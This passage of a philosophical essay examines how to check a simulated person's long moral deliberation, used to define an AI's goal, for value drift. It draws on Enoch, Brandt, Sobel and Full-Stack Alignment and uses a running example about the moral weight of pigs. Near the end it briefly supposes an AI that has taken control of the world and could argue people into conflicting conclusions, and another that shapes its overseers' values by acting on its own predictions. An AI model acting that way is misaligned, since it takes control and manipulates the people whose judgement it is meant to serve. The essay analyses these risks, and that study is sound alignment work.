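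She could have arrived at it in two ways. Perhaps she studied how pigs' brains process pain, looked for a good reason to count it for less, and couldn't find one. Or perhaps the designers gave her a dog for company, and after three centuries without meeting another human she felt closer to animals than to people. She then came across the same arguments about pigs' brains, and now sincerely believes they persuaded her.

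### Six possible judges

Her original self has an obvious claim to be the judge, because the AI's goal was supposed to come from her values and the process hasn't changed her. But her verdict depends on the question. She says no if asked whether pigs should count equally, but probably yes if asked whether she would want to follow a good argument that they should. It isn't clear why her opinion about how to change her mind should outrank her opinion about pigs. A philosophical essay on idealized values that circulated on AI safety forums raises the same problem about someone who wants a colleague to fail and wishes she didn't. The second desire doesn't deserve to win just because it is about the first.

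Her later self knows more, because she has held both views and can explain what she thinks was wrong with the old one. But she approves of the change whether she studied pigs or lived with the dog, so her approval doesn't show which one changed her mind. As the essay points out, a good brainwasher could make the victim remember the brainwashing as the moment she realized the truth.

A panel of intermediate selves could include a copy from every tenth year, or 30 copies over three centuries. If she changed her mind shortly after year 50, then 25 copies hold the new view and a majority vote approves it. If she made the same change for the same reasons shortly after year 250, only 5 copies hold the new view and the panel rejects it. So the vote mostly measures how long she has held the view.

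The designers are outside the simulated deliberation and can argue with each other, consult other people and take the blame if they get it wrong. But they have to decide what counts as drift before the deliberation starts, so they can only judge kinds of change, not the particular change that occurs. If they think giving animals equal weight is absurd, they may write a rule against it, and the AI's goal will then reflect their view of animals instead of the simulated person's.

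A formal rule isn't affected by loneliness or fatigue, and anyone can inspect it in advance. It might accept any change that follows from a new fact and a principle she already held. On the first day, she believed that pain is bad in itself and that humans matter more than pigs. If only the belief about pain is a principle, equal weight for pigs and humans may well follow from it once she has studied pigs' brains, but it doesn't follow if both beliefs are principles. Applying the rule therefore requires specifying which of her beliefs are principles, and she may not know.

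Finally, the deliberator could build her own safeguards. She could spend her first ten years studying how reflection goes wrong, and then design checks with far more knowledge than the designers had. In one forum discussion, a critic of indirect normativity argued that this isn't enough. We can already name ways in which idealized reflection might fail, for instance by twisting the people who do it. Judging these outcomes to be failures requires a partial standard that didn't come from the process, so we can't define human values as whatever the process produces. A better understanding of values might let us include the check in the definition.

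Someone replied that the people inside the simulation can name the failures too. They can develop a theory, quarantine part of the process and examine it from outside, so they would prevent any failure we can foresee. The critic called this an almost fully general answer, since it leaves every problem to wiser versions of ourselves. Those versions might think of a problem only after it had already changed them, just as the deliberator might grow fond of the dog before she thought to be suspicious of it.

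The other participant also asked why people today are better placed to solve these problems. The critic answered that we understand the pressures on us now better than those on a simulated person in the distant future, and that we agree more with our own values than with hers. The first reason is good, but the second favours whoever is asking, because the deliberator in year 300 also agrees more with her own values than with ours.

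### The charge of smuggled values

The trouble with the six judges suggests a general argument against checking for value drift at all:

1. To tell drift from growth, a check has to look at what the deliberator concludes or at how she got there.
2. A check on her conclusions has to say which ones are acceptable, and that takes a view about values.
3. A check on how she got there lets through anything that a calm, consistent person with a good memory could conclude, including abhorrent things.
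4. Choosing calm, consistency and memory as the marks of good reflection also takes a view about values.
5. The deliberation was supposed to find out which values to adopt, so the designers aren't entitled to a view about values when they check it.
6. Therefore any check assumes part of the answer it was meant to protect.

The third step seems right. Someone who decides that neither pigs nor strangers matter can be just as consistent as someone who decides that both do. The essay on idealized values allows for a perfectly coherent agent who wants as much suffering as possible.

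The fourth step is less obvious, because qualities like calm sound neutral. In the pig example, they aren't.

| Requirement | The view of pigs it tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Equal weight, because the old view has to explain why equal pains count differently |
| Respect for strong intuitions | The old view, because it is the one she started with |
| Vivid imagination | Equal weight if she imagines a slaughterhouse, the old view if she imagines a child whom animal research could save |
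| Calm | The old view, if only horror would have changed her mind |

The designers could ask which requirements the deliberator herself would choose after proper reflection, but "proper" is the word they are trying to define. The essay compares this to choosing a voting system by holding a vote under the best voting system. The designers could also add more checking. Ten copies might examine each step of her reasoning for a thousand years, but there is no clear reason to stop there rather than use a hundred copies, a million years, or another group to check the checkers. Benado, who defends an ideal observer theory of morality, answers a similar objection that the theory's standard would need a further standard to justify it.

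### Enoch's question

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch attacked theories that say something is good for you because you would want it if you were better informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) summarizes his argument. It makes sense to change the batteries in your watch, because there is a correct time and a watch with fresh batteries is more likely to show it. But if the reading on your watch determined what time it was, any reading would be right, and you would have no reason to change the batteries.

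Resets, fresh copies and a calm environment also make sense if the deliberator is trying to discover something. But Christiano's definition makes her output the AI's goal, whatever it is. Under that definition, even a deranged deliberator's output isn't a mistake. Enoch would therefore say that the designers must either accept whatever she happens to want, which will often be terrible, or admit that they are aiming at something other than her conclusions.

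Sobel argued in 1994 that full-information theories were unworkable, but he thinks they can answer this objection because information and experience give a person an accurate idea of her options. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, even though she would love it. To find out which ice cream a person likes best, a tester might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order. These steps make her better informed about the flavours, and the tester doesn't need an opinion about which one should win. Sobel also finds it odd to accuse these theories of rigging the result, because hardly anyone can predict what a fully informed person would want.

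This is a good defence of some of the safeguards. Varying the order of the moral cases is much like varying the order of the flavours, and accurate memories of the options are useful. But living with the dog didn't give the deliberator any false beliefs about pigs, and it may have taught her something about animals that her original self didn't know. Sobel's argument is also about a person's own well-being, though he believes it extends to reasons for action. When she decides how much pigs matter, she isn't choosing something she will experience herself. Enoch wasn't persuaded, and he replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

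Another defence of idealization compares it to how we treat colour. Even if being red just means looking red to people, we can still say that they should look in daylight and with healthy eyes. But people readily agree on daylight because most of them see much the same thing in it, and no setting for judging the importance of pigs is as uncontroversial.

Enoch allows that his argument doesn't refute someone who offers an idealized account as a replacement for our confused ordinary idea of value. The designers are in a similar position. They can say that they trust calm people more than deranged ones and would like the AI's goal to come from a calm person. This isn't inconsistent or ad hoc, but by saying it they concede that they have made a value judgement.

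### Brandt's therapy

The philosopher Richard Brandt tried to design a procedure that doesn't depend on value judgements. Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* that Brandt wanted "good" to mean what someone would desire after "value-free reflection", which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly pictures every relevant fact, drawing on the science of her day, public evidence and logic. Nobody may influence her through prestige, rewards, punishments, evaluative language or artificially induced feelings. The desires she has at the end count as rational.

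Much of this would be easy to arrange for a simulated deliberator. Her computer could show her the facts about pigs every morning, and she would have nobody to impress.

Brandt wanted the therapy to separate rational desires from irrational ones. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that it instead separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, because it mostly undoes accidental associations from childhood. If that is right, the designers would need a further reason to think the AI should pursue healthy desires. They probably have one, but it is a value judgement.

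Brandt also argued that people who had gone through the therapy would choose to live in a utilitarian society. According to *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, this choice depends mainly on the benevolence they already had. Similarly, a kind volunteer might finish the therapy caring deeply about pigs, while a callous one might learn the same facts and remain indifferent. Both attitudes would pass the therapy. To that extent it is value-free, but only because the answer to the question about pigs depends on the values the volunteer already had.

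The ban on evaluative language isn't very neutral. A deliberator who could never read that a practice is cruel or unfair would miss most of moral philosophy, and views that people usually reach through moral argument would be at a disadvantage.

### Change that follows a person's own standards

A more ambitious proposal takes the standard from the deliberator's own mind. It comes from a research project on building a theory of ethics into an AI. The project assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of a person's brain. The AI looks for a decision procedure that matches the brain's causal structure, compresses its behaviour as well as possible and interprets the person charitably. This procedure includes higher-order criteria, the standards she uses to decide what to value or how to decide. A change in her values counts as legitimate if it comes from satisfying these criteria,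 and as a distortion if it comes from anything else, such as noise, bias or mere association.

This distinguishes the two routes to giving animals equal weight, which her later self's approval couldn't do. Studying pigs' brains changed her mind through her own standards of evidence, while the dog changed it by association.

The project's author thinks Christiano's method of simulating the whole person is the wrong starting point, because it copies her biases as well as her reasoning. The author compares the usual safeguards to epicycles, the extra circles astronomers once added to save a mistaken model of the planets. The author thinks it would be cleaner to work out what good normative reasoning is and extrapolate only that.

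A commenter asked how anyone could tell a distortion from a legitimate standard, since one person's bias may be another's taste, and a person's distortions may be much of what makes her unique. The author answered that a distortion is any change that the person's higher-order criteria don't govern, and that only her other criteria can overrule a criterion. This works when it is clear which criteria she has. But suppose she has always favoured humans the way people favour their families. That could be one of her standards or a habit she never examined. The AI would have to judge which interpretation compresses her behaviour better and which is more charitable, and those two tests might give different answers.

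Another commenter argued that a being that could predict every particle in her brain wouldn't need to attribute any wants to her, so it matters whose idea of a good explanation the AI uses. The author replied that a physical state counts as a want if it plays the right role, so wants are real. That may well be true, but the designers still have to specify the role.

The proposal also protects bad standards. Some people hold their moral views partly for status and would rather not reconsider them. If a person's deepest criteria included never questioning that humans come first, the AI would treat giving animals equal weight as a distortion, however good the evidence about pigs.

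### Taking a stance openly

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) accept in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these judgements are unavoidable, though they are writing about AI systems and institutions rather than simulated deliberators. They argue that a model that records only people's preferences can't distinguish moral progress, such as the rejection of slavery, from an arbitrary shift in taste. Guarding against harmful value drift requires "a stance on which values are 'better'". Asking what people would want under better conditions doesn't avoid this, because someone has to decide what counts as full information.

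They think the stance can be modest, concerning the structure of values rather than their content. For example, one value may improve on another by correcting an error or omission in it. When two values conflict, as honesty and tact often do, a more comprehensive value may explain when each should take priority. Respect for the person you are talking to, for instance, might explain when to be blunt.

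On this account, the deliberator could say that her old concern about pain had left out pigs, and that giving their pain equal weight corrects the omission. But someone who began with equal weight and came to favor people could say that her concern about pain had left out whatever is special about them. Both descriptions have the structure the account requires. Using the check to choose between them requires already knowing what was really missing, which is what the deliberator was trying to find out.

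Edelman and colleagues also point out that deciding what to ask requires a theory of value. To discover whether someone values integrity, you have to know which trade-offs would reveal it. This is a problem for the list of a hundred moral questions that the designers might use as a baseline. Suppose her answers to questions about animals each move by 0.5 and nothing else changes. If the list has two such questions, her measured drift is 0.01. If it has thirty, her drift is 0.15. Whether an alarm set at 0.1 goes off therefore depends on how many questions about animals the designers thought worth including.

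### How much a check has to assume

The argument against checks is weakest at its fifth step. The designers may not know which values are right, but that doesn't mean they know nothing about the question.

People with almost any values can agree that some outcomes are failures. Whatever a deliberator values, she has to work out what it implies, so losing her memory or her ability to follow a proof is bad for nearly every goal. A test for insanity therefore assumes very little about which values are right. Some conclusions are also uncontroversially bad. According to the essay on idealized values, hardly any of the many ways to idealize a person are likely to leave him wanting to eat as many bricks as possible. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting system can still reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

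A weak filter also assumes far less than a full theory of value. Picking out the right conclusion from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits of information. A filter that rejects 90% of them supplies only about 3.3 bits, so the deliberator still has to supply the other five-sixths. In the discussion about people who could name failures from outside, another participant argued similarly that the designers don't need a finished theory of human values. They only need to think enough in advance to give the deliberators a core set of considerations from which they can find the rest. The critic agreed, but thought a theory of values would help to supply that core.

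However, counting bits doesn't show whether a filter rejects the right things. A filter that removed a tenth of the possible conclusions would supply only about 0.15 bits, but if that tenth contained every conclusion that gives animals equal weight, the designers would have decided the question about pigs before she started.

Designers can't stay neutral by leaving the process alone, because the starting state, the length of the deliberation and the contents of the library all make her more likely to reach some conclusions than others. Without checks, even a dog that somebody added to the simulation as a kindness could affect her conclusions, and through them the future of the universe. This doesn't justify any particular check.

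Whether a check is worth having depends partly on how bad it is to let a bad result through compared with losing a good one. Suppose 10% of deliberations go badly wrong, and a check stops 90% of those but also 20% of the good ones. It then prevents a bad result in 9% of all cases and a good one in 18%, so it is worthwhile only if letting a bad result through is more than twice as bad as losing a good one. Almost everyone would say this is true of a universe full of suffering, but people would disagree about a universe where pigs are given slightly too much moral weight.

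This suggests making the checks strict about some questions and lenient about others. A commenter on the essay argued that the more certain you are of a conviction, the more you stand to lose by handing it over to a process you don't understand. Someone who feels sure that torture is wrong but has no settled view about future generations could protect the conviction and let reflection settle the rest. The volunteer could mark such convictions before she started. This seems sensible to me for the conviction about torture, but many slaveholders would have marked their right to own slaves.

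### A theory of method, or a count of civilizations

The critic of the induction argument for handover notes thinks something more basic is missing, a good theory of what it means to handle philosophical arguments correctly. Without one, nobody can show that a system does so. Such a theory would also justify choosing one procedure over another. According to the charge of smuggled values, the designers can't justify that choice.

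The critic could imagine two forms for it. It might be a set of instructions that people or emulations could follow to assess arguments safely, along with evidence that the instructions work. But ordinary language is vague, and people have weaknesses that no one has discovered yet. Or it might be a set of algorithms that reason about philosophy in a formal language, with a reliable way to translate arguments into it. Researchers are very far from knowing how to build that. The critic wasn't optimistic about either form. Still, mathematicians wrote sound proofs long before anyone formalized logic, so deliberators might make progress in ethics before they have a complete theory of how they are doing it.

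In 2026, the same critic suggested another way to gather evidence. The discussion was about an imagined AI that has taken control of the world on your behalf and is waiting for instructions. You suspect that it could talk you into several incompatible answers to the same philosophical question, even if it said only what it believed. It has also shown poor judgement. It told you that only minimizing suffering matters, but by "suffering" it turned out to mean something like "training loss", the measure of error that AI training reduces.

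The usual response is to ask the AI what you would conclude if you were wiser and had more time. One critic worried that they were already too corrupted or biased to serve as the starting point. The alternative was to have the AI simulate thousands of civilizations and store all their philosophical conclusions in a secure database. At first, nobody would read the arguments. Simple programs would count what percentage of civilizations thought they had solved ethics, how many clusters the solutions fell into, and which features of a civilization correlated with which conclusions. People could then decide which clusters looked safe enough to examine.

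The other participant at first thought this was a plan for the AI to pick out appealing examples of reasoning. If you trust it to do that, he asked, why not have it do ten thousand years of philosophy itself, using only methods you would accept? The objection doesn't apply to the database because the AI doesn't select anything, although someone still has to trust it to run the simulations honestly.

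A percentage can't persuade anyone the way an argument can, and the counts would be useful evidence about convergence. If civilizations with very different histories nearly all came to give animals equal weight, the deliberator's dog would look much less important. But the counts could mislead. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 civilizations are careful and 5% of those believe they have solved ethics, while half of the 800 hasty ones believe they have. Of the 410 that claim a solution, only ten are careful. To correct for this, the programs would need to recognize which civilizations are careful, which again requires a judgement about method. The percentages also depend on which civilizations the AI chooses to simulate.

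### From hypothetical to real deliberation

The essay on idealized values ends by giving up the search for a single authoritative self. A friend of the author was distressed to think that his idealized self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. The essay replies that the friend can refuse to follow that self, because our hypothetical selves are advisers and we choose how far to trust them. The author would defer readily to a version of himself who had merely seen more of the world, and less readily as that self became more alien.

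A hypothetical deliberation doesn't allow this, because nobody can hear the conclusion and reject it before it is adopted. Living people could, which is one attraction of Christiano's later plan to have them deliberate under an AI's protection. In a first version, they would eventually review everything the AI had seen and done and score it from −1 to 1, where 0 meant that nothing morally relevant had happened. He then developed this into his product of retained value.

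Christiano expects real deliberation to be safer and easier to implement than simulated deliberation. Nobody has to specify a person's mind with a mathematical formula, or worry about what the formula does in conditions no one has observed. People can keep their friends and families, notice when someone stops making sense, and change the rules as they learn. They can also ask why someone's values have changed, for example if that person comes to care more about pigs than about people.

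But they would also lose most of the safeguards that a simulation allows. Nobody can restart a living person from a checkpoint, or ask her original self what she thinks of the person she has become. The deliberators' mistakes would harm real people, and rivals with their own AIs may not give them enough time to deliberate. They would still have to settle who takes part and whose view prevails when they disagree, and animals would have no vote in decisions about them.

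The greatest new danger is that the AI is no longer isolated from the people whose conclusions it is waiting for. It protects them from other AIs and provides whatever they need to think well, so it has many opportunities to influence them, even unintentionally. For example, it might wrongly predict that they will decide to give animals equal weight, and prepare by closing the farms and filling the parks with friendly pigs. Growing up with the pigs could then lead their children to give animals equal weight, making the prediction come true.

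One participant in a discussion of the proposal thought hypothetical deliberation was more robust than real deliberation because the AI can correct a poor guess about a hypothetical person, while its early mistakes in a real deliberation become part of the process.

The difference may also shrink with time. Christiano agrees that most people in a real deliberation would probably become emulations eventually, for the speed and other advantages. They would then face many of the same risks of insanity and drift as the simulated deliberator, though other people would be there to notice. The same participant suggested combining the two approaches: people could first use real deliberation to reach a period of stability, and then define a hypothetical deliberation that the AI can't influence. By then they would know much more about long reflection than anyone does now, and could use that knowledge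 in the definition. But they would also have lived under the AI's protection for years, and any influence it had on them would affect the definition too.
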